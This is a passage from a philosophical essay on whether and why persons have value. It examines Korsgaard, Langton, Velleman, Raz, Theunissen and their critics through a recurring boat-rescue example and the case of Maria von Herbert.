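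Langton mentions a defence by Allen Wood, another interpreter of Kant, who distinguishes the source of a thing's existence from the source of its value. Someone can bring good things into existence without being good, but the source of those things' value may be more like a source of advice. If Carla's patients take her recommendations as authoritative, they must respect her authority as a doctor. But Carla had her medical knowledge before she recommended anything. Wood is a realist, so he can say that people have worth first and that their choices matter because of it. Korsgaard can't easily say this, because she wants choosing to explain value.

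The last step faces a different problem: even if Ana must value her own capacity to choose, she may not have to value Ben's. Korsgaard's early answer, which *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* quotes, was that Ana would then be giving a reason extra weight because it was hers, even though its weight came from her humanity, which Ben also has. This answer is persuasive if Ana values humanity as such, but not if she values only her own.

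In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard added an argument based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that there can be no essentially private language. Stern and Watts (2019) explain in *Valuing humanity* that, on this argument, reasons must be public, so if Ana's humanity can give her a reason, it can give Ben one too. Critics answered that an egoist's reasons are already public in the only sense that Wittgenstein's argument could require. Ben can understand why Ana wants the boat to come to her rock, and even agree that she has good reason to want it, while still wanting it to come to his.

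### Langton and Maria von Herbert

Langton's main concern is what sort of value people would have if the argument worked. Korsgaard (1983) argued, against Moore, that rational choice can make a thing good, and proposed calling such goodness objective as long as its conditions are met. Langton replies that this makes objectivity too easy to achieve. If strawberry ice cream is good on condition that someone likes it, it would be objectively good whenever someone does.

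Langton prefers a test from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love things because they are good, or whether things are good because the gods love them. She compares an umpire who calls "Out!" after watching the ball with a boss who says "Out!" to fire an employee. The umpire tries to report what happened, while the boss's words make it true that the employee is out. On this test, value is objective only if valuing resembles the umpire's call.

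Extrinsic value can pass this test. Kant thought that happiness is good only when it accompanies a good will, roughly the will of someone committed to doing what is right. Korsgaard's explanation is that happiness becomes good because such a person chooses it. Langton thinks Kant's main reason was that only such a person deserves to be happy. If so, the value of happiness is extrinsic but still objective, because nobody's choice determines who deserves happiness.

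By 1998 Korsgaard had come to think that people confer value even on themselves. This sounds paradoxical, because a person's unconditional value would then depend on a condition. Langton resolves this by separating "unconditional" from "intrinsic". Self-deception is a relation a person has to herself, and she could have it even if she were alone in the universe, so being self-deceived is an internal property. Likewise, if Ana has value because she values herself, a perfect duplicate of Ana would also value herself and have the same value. Such value meets Moore's definition of intrinsic value, yet it exists only because someone confers it. Langton concludes that Moore was wrong to think that intrinsic value must be objective.

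Maria von Herbert's case shows why this matters. In her first letter, she told Kant that she had read about the categorical imperative, his unconditional moral law, and that it didn't help. Kant answered with a long letter about friendship and deception. In January 1793 she wrote that she felt a vast emptiness inside and around her. She said that morality was too easy for her and that she wanted only to shorten her life. She asked Kant for something to take the emptiness away. He did not reply, and she killed herself in 1803.

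As Langton describes her, Maria valued nothing, not even herself. If people have value only because they value themselves, then Maria had no value, and she was right to think that she didn't matter. Happiness would not have been good for her either, since she no longer wanted it. Langton takes Korsgaard to accept something close to this. Korsgaard had written that when someone commits suicide because he feels worthless, it is hard to say that he has done wrong, because he violates no value he still believes in.

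Kant would probably have denied that anyone can stop valuing herself entirely. Langton replies that Maria's worth would still depend on a condition, even if people always happened to meet it. Her reply seems right, because Dina would matter even if she had lost all self-regard.

### Whether Kant made the argument

Langton thinks Kant agreed with her. In his lectures on ethics, Kant said that God commands what is right because it is the moral law, and that not even God is the law's author. She infers that human reason isn't its author either. On her reading, Maria had a dignity that she could not lose by ceasing to believe in it.

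Korsgaard relies on a passage in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, which she reads as reasoning back from things whose value depends on a condition to something whose value does not. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that the passage contains this regress. He thinks Kant is only surveying candidates for an objective end and never holds that people are special because they confer value on what they choose.

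Nyholm, in *On Kant's Idea of Humanity as an End in Itself*, objects to any reading of the Formula of Humanity as a claim that rational nature has a special value. Kant apparently thought this formula equivalent to his Formula of Universal Law, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone, but the second formula doesn't seem to involve a claim that anything in particular is valuable. Korsgaard, in her early work, held that the Formula of Humanity is the stricter of the two. Nyholm's objection counts against both Wood's and Korsgaard's readings, and perhaps also against Langton's, since she too thinks Kant's ethics rests on the value of persons.

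The argument could be sound even if Kant never made it. But Timmermann also complains that Korsgaard blurs Kant's distinction between moral and nonmoral goodness, and this bears on the argument itself. A slice of cake is good in that someone will enjoy it, but this doesn't oblige anyone to respect the cake. If choosing the cake gives it only nonmoral goodness, we need a further reason to think the chooser has a dignity that others must respect.

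### Korsgaard's later version

In 1986 Korsgaard tended to think her argument showed that humanity has something like intrinsic value. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says instead that we should explain value in terms of valuing. She now takes the argument to show that a person can't value anything else without valuing herself.

This allows her to give up the claim that whatever makes other things valuable must itself be valuable. People value different kinds of things in different ways. Someone can show that she values poetry by writing it, or by publishing a scathing review of bad verse. Korsgaard thinks that we normally value people by treating what they choose or care about as worth something. Suppose Ana waves to the boat only because her survival matters to her. She is then treating her own interests as we treat the interests of people we value. Valuing a person consists in acting this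 way, so she doesn't need to infer her own value from the fact that she makes other things valuable.

This reply avoids the objection about the blue paint, but it makes valuing oneself require much less than self-respect. A man who despises himself but still eats lunch because he is hungry would count as valuing himself. The reply also works only when a person acts on an interest because it is hers. If Dina gives her daughter the last of the food, she may think the child's hunger matters because the child does. That shows she values her daughter, but not that she values herself.

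Korsgaard also has a new answer to the person who values only her own humanity. Someone can value her own intelligence, and take care not to damage it, without caring about anyone else's. But if Ben says that he may vote because he is a citizen, he can't deny that Carla's citizenship gives her the same right. Korsgaard thinks that humanity similarly gives people the standing to make their own ends count. She compares force to taking away someone's vote, and deception to tampering with the ballot. Even Kant's duties to oneself fit the comparison, since staying sober is like not going drunk to the polls.

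But a citizen who appeals to her right to vote has already accepted the law that gives every citizen that right. It isn't clear that someone who merely pursues her ends has accepted anything similar. A burglar can take the silver without claiming a right to it. In the *Groundwork*, Kant called the step to other people a postulate and promised to support it later, and Korsgaard admits that one could raise many concerns about whether the argument works.

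She does have some evidence that choosing involves a claim on others. People expect others not to interfere with their plans, and to help when they are in serious need. If the rescuer rowed past Ana for fun, Ana would probably feel wronged as well as frightened, which would make it hard for her to deny that Ben could make the same complaint. The argument applies to nearly everyone, since nearly everyone resents such treatment, but it would not apply to a consistent egoist who resented other people's indifference to her no more than she resents bad weather.

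Korsgaard adds that people represent themselves as ends in another way, which Kant overlooked. Before Ana makes any choice that others should respect, she has already treated what is good for her as good absolutely, that is, as worth pursuing. Most of what she pursues, such as food and freedom from pain, is good for her as an animal. Korsgaard concludes that Ana values herself as a being for whom things can be good or bad, and must therefore value other animals too. Korsgaard thinks it is a less obvious interpretation that Ana values her animal needs only because they belong to a rational being, since in looking after themselves people do rationally what every animal does naturally.

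### Whether this answers Langton

Erkan tries to defend a modified version of Korsgaard's theory against Langton, Sangiovanni and Paul Guyer. Guyer objects that a rational agent who creates values has no evident reason to respect anyone else's ends, unless our idea of rational agency already includes morality. Erkan answers that people form their commitments together with others and endorse reasons that also apply in similar situations, and that these reasons depend on abilities all human beings share. He takes from Langton the idea that the value people confer on themselves can be both relational and intrinsic.

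When Erkan discusses a despondent woman much like Maria, however, he accepts the consequence that Langton finds intolerable. On his account, nothing is valuable for the woman because she values nothing, and a society made up entirely of such people would have no values. If she takes her own life because she feels worthless, she violates no value that she still holds. This position is consistent, but it doesn't answer Langton's objection to Korsgaard, which is that Maria is wrong about herself. Erkan's account gives us no way to say so. His appeal to shared values may also make Dina's case harder, because her society's shared values don't include her.

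Erkan works mainly from Korsgaard's earlier writings, but Korsgaard's 2021 paper supports a better reply. Maria wrote to Kant asking him to take away the emptiness she felt. If she wrote only because she wanted relief, she was treating her own suffering as something that mattered. By Korsgaard's test, she would then still have valued herself to some extent, and her sincere belief that she was worthless would conflict with her writing the letter.

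A person can be so depressed that she no longer acts on any interest of her own. Korsgaard can reply that even if she chooses nothing for a month, she keeps the standing that comes with being able to choose, just as someone who never votes is still a citizen. Things can also still go well or badly for her, so other people, who treat their own good as worth pursuing, must treat hers the same way. This would also cover a newborn slave, who can't yet make rational choices but for whom things can already be good or bad.

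On the later view, Maria matters whatever she thinks of herself, which removes the worst consequence Langton found in the earlier view. Her value still isn't objective by Langton's test, because Korsgaard explains why Maria matters by what other agents must value, whereas Langton thinks they must value her because she matters. Imagining a world in which everyone is as inert as Maria at her worst doesn't settle the dispute. Those of us imagining it are still agents, so Korsgaard can say we must judge that its people matter. Langton can agree with that judgement but say Korsgaard gives the wrong reason for it.

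### A commitment or a property

Even if every step of the argument works, it shows that each of us must value humanity, which leaves open whether humanity is valuable. Stern connects this with a criticism by Barry Stroud, who argued in 1968 that arguments of this type can show only what we have to believe, not that it is true. For example, even if nobody could get out of bed without believing that the day would go well, the belief would still be false on bad days.

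Korsgaard replies that value, like colour, is accessible only from the point of view of those who experience it. From outside we can explain why people see red or value themselves, but we shouldn't expect to find the redness or the value there. She tells anyone who thinks that reasons are unreal to go and make a choice. The philosopher Allan Gibbard defends her on this point. He thinks that asking whether humanity is valuable means asking whether to value it, and that the answer is yes for anyone who can't decide to do anything without valuing it.

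This reply works only if there is no independent fact about value that we could get wrong. A belief that the coming day will go well can be false even if we couldn't avoid holding it, because the day may still go badly. If Moore is right that value also exists independently of us, we might all be unable to avoid valuing humanity and still be mistaken. If he is wrong, Korsgaard's argument establishes as much as we could reasonably ask. The conclusion therefore relies on the same rejection of realism as the second step.

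If the argument succeeds, it therefore establishes a commitment that every agent has. The commitment gives every person a standing, but that standing is not a property that explains why others should value her. This is still more than Perry or Lewis could offer Dina. Korsgaard can say that Dina's owner is mistaken, because he treats his own ends as worth pursuing on grounds that apply equally to hers. But his mistake is a kind of inconsistency, and to most people the wrong of slavery seems to have more to do with Dina than with whether her owner is consistent.

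Stern and Watts describe a related worry that the argument makes morality rest on each person's interest in being an agent. They also think the argument may prove too much. Korsgaard says we must value our humanity if we are to value anything at all, which seems to make humanity the only thing that gives life meaning. But a teacher can value teaching for its own sake, and think others should value it too, without thinking her life would be pointless if she had to give it up. Similarly, someone could respect humanity in herself and others without making it the source of all meaning in her life.

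A commitment of this kind restricts how an agent may rank her options, but it doesn't assign a number to each person. The rescuer must treat Ana's survival as worth something, and Ben's and Carla's too, but the argument doesn't show that two survivals are worth twice as much as one, or that there is any total for her to increase. If a person's value is a standing like citizenship, it isn't obvious that there should be more of it, since a country doesn't show its citizens greater respect by having a larger population. Korsgaard's other idea, that people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, is easier to connect with a measure, because a life can go better or worse for the person who lives it.

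## Whether people have value because their lives can be good for them

If the boat reaches Ana, she will probably have many more years that are good for her. The philosophers Joseph Raz and David Velleman think those years matter only because Ana does, so they can't explain why she matters. If Raz and Velleman are right, Ana must have a value that doesn't consist in being good for anyone.

### The dependence argument

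In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, Velleman (1999) recalls hearing another philosopher defend his right to live and die as a smoker. The remarks offended Velleman, who was beginning a year of chemotherapy. The smoker treated an early death as a loss that enough pleasure could make up for. Velleman came to think this left out the smoker himself, since the man's gains and losses could hardly matter if the man didn't matter.

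To explain why, Velleman uses Stephen Darwall's analysis of what is good for a person as whatever it would be rational to want for that person's sake. A person's good can't simply be whatever she has reason to want, or nobody could rationally want anything unselfish. Wanting something for Ana's sake means wanting it out of concern for her. So if Ana didn't merit concern, a warm blanket could still be good for her, but nobody would have any reason to want her to have it. Velleman thinks self-hatred illustrates the point, since people who feel worthless after doing something shameful may stop caring whether their lives go well.

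Raz argues along similar lines. In general form, the argument is:

1. Some things have value because they are good for someone or something.
2. What is good for a thing matters only if that thing matters.
3. If that thing matters only because it is good for something else, the something else must matter too, and so on.
4. The chain has to end, or nothing in it would matter.
5. It can end only with something whose value doesn't consist in being good for anything.
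6. Such chains end with people, because people are valuers.
7. So people have nonrelational value.

Step 2 is easiest to accept when the good thing is only a means. Spreading lies about an election may help the white nationalist cause, but this is no reason to spread them, because the cause is pernicious. The argument also requires step 2 to hold for things that are good for someone in their own right, such as friendship or music, which is much more controversial.

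Velleman identifies the value at the end of the chain with what Kant called dignity. He thinks that a person is usually the best judge of what is good for her, but that she has no special authority about her own dignity. On this view, Maria von Herbert was consistent when she thought herself worthless and lost interest in her future, but she was wrong about her worth. Velleman also denies that we can weigh a person's dignity against her interests. He argues that her interests matter only because she does, just as a means matters only because of its end. He infers that nobody may sell himself into slavery at any price.

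These conclusions go well beyond the seven steps. Velleman acknowledges in a note that he makes a leap in equating the value we appreciate when we care about someone with the value we appreciate when we respect her, and he defends the equation elsewhere. People want things for a dog's sake too, but few Kantians think dogs have dignity. The steps might therefore establish only that Ana merits concern.

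### A theory on which all value is relational

Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, agrees that people have value but denies that any value is nonrelational. She hypothesizes that to be good is to be good for someone or something. A nourishing meal and a conversation with a friend are good because they do someone good. She finds it hard to understand how anything could be good without being able to change something for the better, though she doesn't share Mackie's worry that nonrelational goodness would be too strange to exist. She doesn't claim to have proved her hypothesis, but people are a hard case for it, so if it can explain their value, that would answer one important objection.

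Moore thought that calling something good for a person could only mean that something good was in that person's life. Theunissen instead takes "good for" to name a relation of fit between a thing and a person. She cites the philosopher Connie Rosati, who writes "x is good for p" as xGp, where G is a relation between x and p, with no separate claim that x is good.

This relation doesn't depend on attitudes. Whether singing would be good for Dina depends on what singing is like and what she is like. Whether she would enjoy it is relevant, but nobody's opinion settles the question, including hers. If she has been a slave for so long that she no longer wants freedom, freedom can still be good for her. So Theunissen's view is relational but not subjective, and it avoids the difficulty that Perry and Lewis had with Dina.

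If people have value because they are good for someone, we need to know for whom. Carla is good for her patients, and most people are good for their friends. But Theunissen doesn't want Carla's value to depend on her role in other people's lives, because she accepts Kant's view that people are ends in themselves. She answers that people can be good for themselves, by which she means good for their own lives.

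People do this by valuing things. Theunissen (2020), quoted in O'Connell's (2021) *The Value of Humanity by Nandi Theunissen*, defines valuing as having a stable motivation to pursue ends that one finds worthwhile, responds to with appropriate emotions and takes into account in decisions over time. Someone who values philosophy may spend Sunday morning at a conference instead of staying in bed. Theunissen follows Aristotle in thinking that human beings live well by pursuing suitable ends in the right way. The capacity to value is valuable because using it well is living well, which is good for the person who does it. Ana has value because she has this capacity. Maria also had value, even when she valued nothing, provided that she could still have come to value things again.

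Dina's owner also values things, including his power over her. If enjoying that power were a way of living well, his own value would rest partly on a capacity for cruelty. Theunissen replies that such enjoyment isn't good for him, and admits that this commits her to an ambitious view of the human good. Her example is a relative who gets in touch only when he needs something. We wish he took a real interest in other people, partly for his own sake, because he is missing out on the pleasure of friendship. The example is convincing about friendship, but a slave owner may have devoted friends among other slave owners. Theunissen says she has only outlined an answer. She adds that people who value the wrong things still have the capacity to value better ones, so the theory doesn't make the owner worthless.

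### From a circle to a simpler reply

In her 2020 book, *The Value of Humanity*, Theunissen accepted that what is good for Ana matters only if Ana matters, and rejected step 5 instead. She argued that the chain could end in a small circle of two relational values, in which Ana has value because she is good for her life, and her life has value because it is good for her.

O'Connell finds it odd to say that a person benefits her life and that her life benefits her in return. He suggests reading this circle in Aristotle's way, so that a living thing does well by engaging in the activities characteristic of its kind. To say that Ana's life is good for her is then just to say that she is engaging in those activities, and she and her life are no longer two separate parties. But a Kantian can then say something very similar, that Ana's life goes better simply because she wills what is right, even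 if she gets nothing further out of it. O'Connell suspects that the real disagreement is about which activities benefit a person, not about whether her value is relational.

By 2023, Theunissen had decided that the book conceded too much, a point she credits to the philosopher Kenneth Walden. She now rejects step 2 for anything that is good for someone in its own right. The boat matters only because of what it can do, so its value does depend on the value of something else. But suppose music enlarges Ana's imagination. Theunissen thinks this enrichment fully explains why listening to it is valuable. She places the value in the relation between Ana and the music, so it doesn't have to come from a prior value in Ana. Theunissen still thinks Ana has value, but for a separate reason. She holds that being valuable is being able to do someone good, and Ana can do herself good.

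Velleman would object that Ana's enrichment matters only if Ana does. An example from Kraut (2020), in *The Value of Humanity, by L. Nandi Theunissen*, supports Theunissen's new position, although he used it against her book. Suppose you could easily stop a creature's great pain without any loss to anyone, but you don't know whether the creature is a human being or an animal. Kraut thinks the way suffering feels is already a reason to relieve it, even before you establish that the creature has value. Velleman could reply that anything able to suffer merits some concern. But then "it merits concern" seems to add little to "it can suffer", and step 2 no longer leads to a value that only persons have.

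Velleman can say that a gardener may ignore what is good for a weed because weeds don't matter. Theunissen needs another explanation, because she accepts that what is good in its own right for any living thing is relevant to what we should do. She agrees with the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni that it makes a difference whether a creature has a perspective from which its own flourishing matters to it. This seems right, but it means that being good for something doesn't by itself determine how much a thing should count.

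If rescuing Ana matters simply because it would be good for her, her value also seems to add nothing to the case for sending the boat. Theunissen says that people's value gives us reason to protect their capacity to live well and to support them in using it. But we would seem to have the same reason if we knew only that living well is good for them. Kraut notes that he doesn't assume he has value before doing something for his own good, and he sees no more need to assume that other people have value before helping them.

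### Walden's objections to the circle

Walden, in *Review of Theunissen, L. Nandi. The Value of Humanity*, compares the circle in Theunissen's 2020 book to a theory on which two beliefs justify each other without outside support. That theory is hard to distinguish from one that treats the pair as a single belief needing no justification. Similarly, we can treat a valuer and her life as one whole. When people talk about Wellington, they mean the man who won at Waterloo, not merely his capacity for valuing. This whole ends the chain without having to be good for anything else, so it may have absolute value even if the valuer and the life each have only relational value.

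Theunissen could reply that "absolute" is ambiguous here. The value of the whole may depend on nothing outside it and still consist in a life's being good for the person who lives it. If being able to live well is a relation Ana has only to herself, like self-deception in Langton's example, her value could be both intrinsic, in Moore's sense, and relational. The objection therefore doesn't refute Theunissen, but it brings her view much closer to the Kantians' than the claim that "all value is relational" suggests.

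Walden also imagines a machine in which each part keeps another working. Two of its parts, the "dingalingdong" and the "tinktinktink", benefit each other, as a valuer and her life supposedly do. Yet the whole machine could be junk. As Walden puts it, "Water does not magically appear when we install the pipes." Mutual benefit could explain how value passes from one thing to another, but not how there came to be any value to pass.

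In the book, Theunissen considered a related principle, that whatever is good for a valuer must derive its value from the valuer's value. She offered aspirin as a counterexample because it is good for preventing something bad, not for producing something good. Walden replies that the difficulty would return if the principle were restricted to things that don't work by preventing harm. Theunissen suggested to him in correspondence that there may be something special about benefiting an organism. Her 2023 chapter develops this idea by applying "benefit" primarily to living things and to artifacts only in an extended sense. On this view, oil is not good for the tinktinktink in the way that food is good for Ana.

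The argument in the 2023 chapter no longer depends on the circle, but we can still ask why value should start with benefits to living things. Theunissen thinks we can describe the relation in other words, such as "enriching" and "suitable", but probably can't analyse it further. Walden mentions the alternative that freedom and rationality make people absolutely valuable, but we can ask the same question about them. MacLean (2025), in *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, sums up a recurring theme in recent essays on Kant by asking why rationality should ground moral value when the ability to fly doesn't. Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and a benefit to a living creature seems at least as good a stopping point as a capacity for reasoning.

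### Goods that seem to benefit nobody

If all value is relational, nothing can be good without being able to benefit someone or something. Kraut gives the example of a soldier who dies in a failed rescue. We rightly admire his courage, but it did nobody any good. Theunissen's account suggests a reply, since she takes virtues to be ways of acting that people need because some human good depends on them. People need courage, and the soldier showed it, although this time it achieved nothing. This explains why courage in general is valuable. It less clearly explains our admiration for this act, which doesn't seem to depend on how useful courage usually is.

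Raz and others argue that some things are good for us only because they are already simply good, not just good for someone. Raz says that reading a certain novel would be good for you because the novel is excellent. In a 2026 article, *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD*, Theunissen agrees that reading the novel would do people good only if they paid attention to what it is like. But she argues that they respond to particular qualities, such as its tenderness or its interesting form, and that these qualities can explain the benefit without a further property of simple goodness. Some of the qualities also involve a response, since a book can't be moving unless it is apt to move people. Her argument removes one reason for believing in nonrelational goodness, but it doesn't rule out such goodness.

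Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, argues that "good for" either merely describes natural facts or reduces to "simply good". For example, "food is good for Ana" might mean only that food keeps her alive, which is not an evaluation, or it might mean that food keeps her alive and that this is simply good. Theunissen answers that the "good for" relation is already evaluative, and she doubts that we can separate natural facts from evaluative ones as sharply as Hurka assumes. Her case is strongest for health and friendship, because it is hard to describe what they do for a person without implying that they are good for her.

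### Why one person's good gives others reasons

Even if being rescued is good for Ana, the person steering the boat might ask why that gives her a reason to help. Moore could reply that Ana's survival is simply good, so everyone has a reason to want it, whereas Theunissen can say only that it is good for Ana. The philosopher David Sussman told Theunissen that her theory seemed to lead to rational egoism, the view that each person has reason to pursue only her own good.

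Theunissen answers with an idea from Thomas Nagel, that we can see why pain is bad without taking the point of view of the person who has it. Nagel concludes that anyone has reason to want a person's pain to stop. He extends this to basic goods such as food and shelter. These goods are relational, because they are good for someone, but Nagel calls them impersonal, because they give everyone reasons.

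Nagel didn't think all relational goods are impersonal. He thought that someone's wish to climb Kilimanjaro gives her a reason to climb it but doesn't give anyone else a reason to want her to succeed. Theunissen disagrees, because people who have no wish to climb mountains can still see what is good about it, since it takes skill, training and often trust between climbers. She proposes that anything we can recognise as a general form of the human good gives everyone reasons. Ana's wish for a lifeless crater to stay as it is would give other people reasons only if caring about such a place is a recognisable way for a human life to go well.

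This greatly extends the range of reasons people have to help one another. Theunissen thinks people should work out a coherent plan for helping, perhaps through activism or by looking after a family. She doesn't conclude that everyone must promote everyone else's ends, which would be impossible. She also thinks people should help others judge for themselves what would be good for them, instead of deciding which ends are best.

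But the egoist can accept everything Theunissen says about Kilimanjaro. Carla can recognise that climbing it would be good for Ben, and even explain why, while denying that this gives her any reason to help him. Korsgaard's argument from public reasons has the same difficulty. Theunissen's realism about the human good explains why everyone can agree on what is good for Ben, but an egoist disputes whether Ben's good is anyone else's concern. Theunissen doesn't claim to have answered the egoist. She notes that Sussman's objection applies to Nagel too, and claims only that if Nagel's basic point is right, her theory can explain our reasons to help others. She calls this argument weaker than the one in her 2020 book.

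In the book, she argued that a valuer is something that can be good for human beings, and that what is good for human beings gives human beings reasons. An egoist would accept the second claim only if it meant that each person's good gives that person reasons.

Moore's answer to the egoist isn't much better. If the person steering the boat admits that Ana's survival is simply good but asks why she should help, Moore can say only that simple goodness gives everyone reasons. Theunissen can say the same about what is good for a human being. So the problem is real, but it isn't a special weakness of relational theories.

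### How strong the reasons are

In his last objection, Walden grants that Ana's good gives other people reasons, but he questions how much those reasons weigh. Motor oil is valuable because it lubricates engines, so we have some reason not to spoil it. But Walden says that, with the right additives, it also makes a reasonable primer for a fence, and sometimes we may have more reason to paint the fence. In the same way, a neighbour's capacity to live well gives Walden a reason not to turn the neighbour's bones into Halloween decorations, but he also has a reason to do it if a spooky house might win him ten pounds of candy corn. The theory has to say more than that there is some reason against doing this in order to rule it out.

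Theunissen follows Raz in thinking that other considerations can't defeat our reasons not to destroy valuable things, and that it is wrong to ignore those reasons. She applies this to all valuable things, so on her view it would be wrong to smash a good chair for fun. Walden thinks smashing the chair may be wasteful, but is wrong only under certain conditions, such as when someone has a right to it. He thinks killing a neighbour is wrong because the neighbour can make binding claims on other people, not because it misuses something valuable.

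Walden seems right about the chair. If the same kind of reason protects both chairs and people, it is either too strong for chairs or too weak for people. Dina's owner has some reason not to damage her capacity to live well, but he also has a financial reason to work her harder, and the theory needs to explain why no profit could justify doing so. In the 2023 chapter, Theunissen says we should protect and support this capacity, but doesn't explain why other reasons can't outweigh that. Velleman answers that nobody can trade a person's dignity for anyone's interests, but this relies on the idea of dignity, which he admits requires more than the dependence argument.

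A theory based on a capacity to live well also has trouble with people who lack that capacity. Kraut quotes Theunissen's book as saying that her account doesn't extend to people in an irreversible coma or people with "profound disabilities". He objects that it isn't pointless to benefit someone who can't benefit herself or anyone else. The 2023 version handles these cases better, because what is good for such a person can matter without her having the value that valuers have. But then the capacity to value no longer explains why her good matters, and it may not explain why anyone's does.

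Kraut also asks whether people might have this capacity to different degrees. If Ana is naturally better able than Ben to live well, it seems to follow that she has more value. Theunissen denies that it makes sense to ask how much value a person has. Kraut replies that we can always ask how good something is, and that a capacity for living well seems like something that could vary. Theunissen could hold that having the capacity at all is enough, just as a person either is or isn't a citizen. But she would have to explain why the extent of the capacity makes no difference to a person's value if the capacity is what makes the person valuable.

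The boat example raises a similar problem about comparing what is good for different people. One trip would be good for Ana, and the other would be good for Ben and for Carla. Hurka argues that to choose between acts that benefit different people, we must ask which outcome is better, and that "better" here can't mean better for one of them. Theunissen replies that he is assuming consequentialism, on which the right act depends on which outcome is best. If one of the people were her sister, she says, she could properly put her sister first without believing that her sister's life mattered more. This is a good reply for the case of a sister, but the person steering the boat is a stranger to all three, and she can't decide where to go just from knowing whom each trip would be good for.

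## Whether persons or states of affairs have value

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, such as Ana surviving while Ben and Carla drown, and Ana herself is not an outcome. Adding her to the list wouldn't help, because the function represents preferences, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that preferences seem to be about states of affairs, or ways things are or might be. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple, and a rescuer who "prefers Ana" prefers that Ana be saved. A separate function could assign numbers to people, but it would rank them against one another, and most philosophers who think that every person has value deny that there is any such ranking.

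If people have value, that value can affect a utility function only through the numbers assigned to outcomes that involve them. Whether this leaves anything out depends on whether value belongs to people or to states of affairs.

### Promoting and respecting

*Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* (Bradley 2006) divides philosophers into Mooreans and Kantians. Mooreans typically hold that value belongs to states of affairs, such as Ana's being happy, or to similar items such as facts. Such value comes in degrees, and adding it makes the world better, other things equal. It also gives someone a reason to promote the valuable state, which means bringing it about or preserving it.

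States of affairs are suited to being the things that have value because they can be very specific. Suppose Bill takes pleasure in Hillary's suffering. A hedonist might want to say it is good that Bill is pleased about something, but bad that he is pleased about her suffering. To say both, the hedonist has to evaluate two states of affairs involving the same man at the same moment.

Kantians typically hold that people themselves have value, and that the right response is to respect or love them. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher in this tradition, argues that our basic evaluative attitudes, such as love, respect and affection, are directed at people, animals and things rather than at facts. For example, a father loves his daughter, not the fact that she exists. Anderson holds that something is valuable in itself if it is rational to value it directly. She concludes that people have such value,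 and that most states of affairs matter only because it makes sense to care about the people or things involved in them.

Bradley objects that states of affairs can't simply get their value from people. Jane might be mildly happy for ten seconds, extremely happy for ten years, or extremely unhappy for ten years. All three states involve the same Jane, so her value can't explain why ten happy years are better than ten happy seconds, or why the unhappy years are bad. But Anderson and Velleman don't have to claim that it does. They can say that Jane's welfare matters because she does, and that how well her life goes determines how much better or worse a state is.

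Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, defends the Moorean side by taking Kant's talk of "ends" literally. On this reading, an end is a goal, something a person can try to bring about. Someone can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but Lucy can't be anyone's goal. But in a paper on love, Velleman says that a person's end can also be whatever she acts for the sake of. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that "end" can mean this, but they think something can be valuable for its own sake without being a goal. That seems right. If the rescuer heads for Ana's rock, her goal is that Ana be safe, and she wants this for Ana's sake. Tucker's argument counts against Kant's choice of word, but it doesn't show that the goal has value and Ana has none.

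### Whether a thing's value is really the value of a state

A Moorean can accept that people speak of valuing things and offer to translate this into talk of valuing states of affairs. Suppose a wilderness is valuable because no human being has touched it. The Moorean would say that the value belongs to the state of affairs that this untouched wilderness exists. This would also preserve Moore's claim that final value depends on internal properties, because being untouched is a relation between the wilderness and people but an internal feature of the larger state. The same translation would work for the example of Princess Diana's dress.

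Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that a thing's existence must be good for the thing to be valuable. Kant held that someone can judge a thing beautiful without placing any value on its existence. Similarly, an admirer of Diana's dress may think that nobody should destroy it, yet not think that the world is better for containing it.

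It is also unclear which state the translation should mention. It could be good that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that it has been made. Or perhaps it would only be bad if the dress ceased to exist, or only if someone deliberately destroyed it. The choice matters when we apply the translation to people. If the only bad state were someone deliberately killing Ana, her value would give us a reason not to murder her but no reason to send the boat.

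The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested another candidate, that it is good that the dress belonged to Diana. This avoids the cart-and-horse objection, because the dress's value doesn't explain why it would be good that Diana owned it. But an admirer can cherish the dress without having any view about whether it was good that Diana owned it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think philosophers want to translate the value of persons and things into the value of states of affairs partly because values are easier to combine if they all belong to the same kind of item. A deeper motive is the idea that to be valuable is to merit being preferred or promoted, which would mean that only states of affairs could be valuable. But it may also be fitting to protect a wilderness or preserve a dress, and if such responses count, there is much less reason to translate. A Moorean could try to analyse love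 and respect as complicated sets of preferences. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think these attitudes are too complex for that to work, though they don't examine any such analysis in detail.

Tucker prefers states for a different reason. Suppose Charlie is valuable because he is kind and diligent. If we assign value both to Charlie and to the state of his being kind and diligent, we seem to count the same value twice. Tucker thinks we should choose the state, because it includes the features that explain the value. He admits that this argument may not be decisive. Counting twice is a mistake only if both values go into the same sum, and a Kantian who thinks that Charlie merits respect doesn't add his value to anything.

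### "It is good that Ana exists"

The simplest translation of "Ana has value" is "it is good that Ana exists". Together with some common assumptions, it gives us a reason to create people:

1. If Ana has value, it is good that she exists.
2. Ana has value because of features that any other person would share.
3. So it would be good, other things equal, if another person existed.
4. We have some reason to bring about what would be good.
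5. So we have some reason to make more people.

The conclusion is surprising to derive from the claim that Ana has value, though it isn't absurd, since the reason might be weak and the burdens of raising a child often outweigh it. Anderson denies that respect for humanity requires us to bring more human beings into existence. T. M. Scanlon says that our reasons to protect human life don't come from the thought that more of it would be better than less. Someone who respects Ana has reasons not to kill or deceive her and to help her when she is in danger, none of which is a reason to have a baby.

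Some people accept the conclusion on other grounds, because they think happy lives make the world better. But they don't think a person's existence alone makes it better. They would say it was better not to create a child who would live in agony, although she would have as much value as anyone else. So even if we should make more happy people, the translation doesn't explain why.

The philosopher Noah Lemos argues that people don't have intrinsic value. He imagines a world full of permanently unconscious people and judges that their existence doesn't make that world any better. Bradley points out that a Kantian can accept this judgment but reject the inference that people lack intrinsic value. Perhaps we should treat unconscious people with respect even though the world is no better for containing them.

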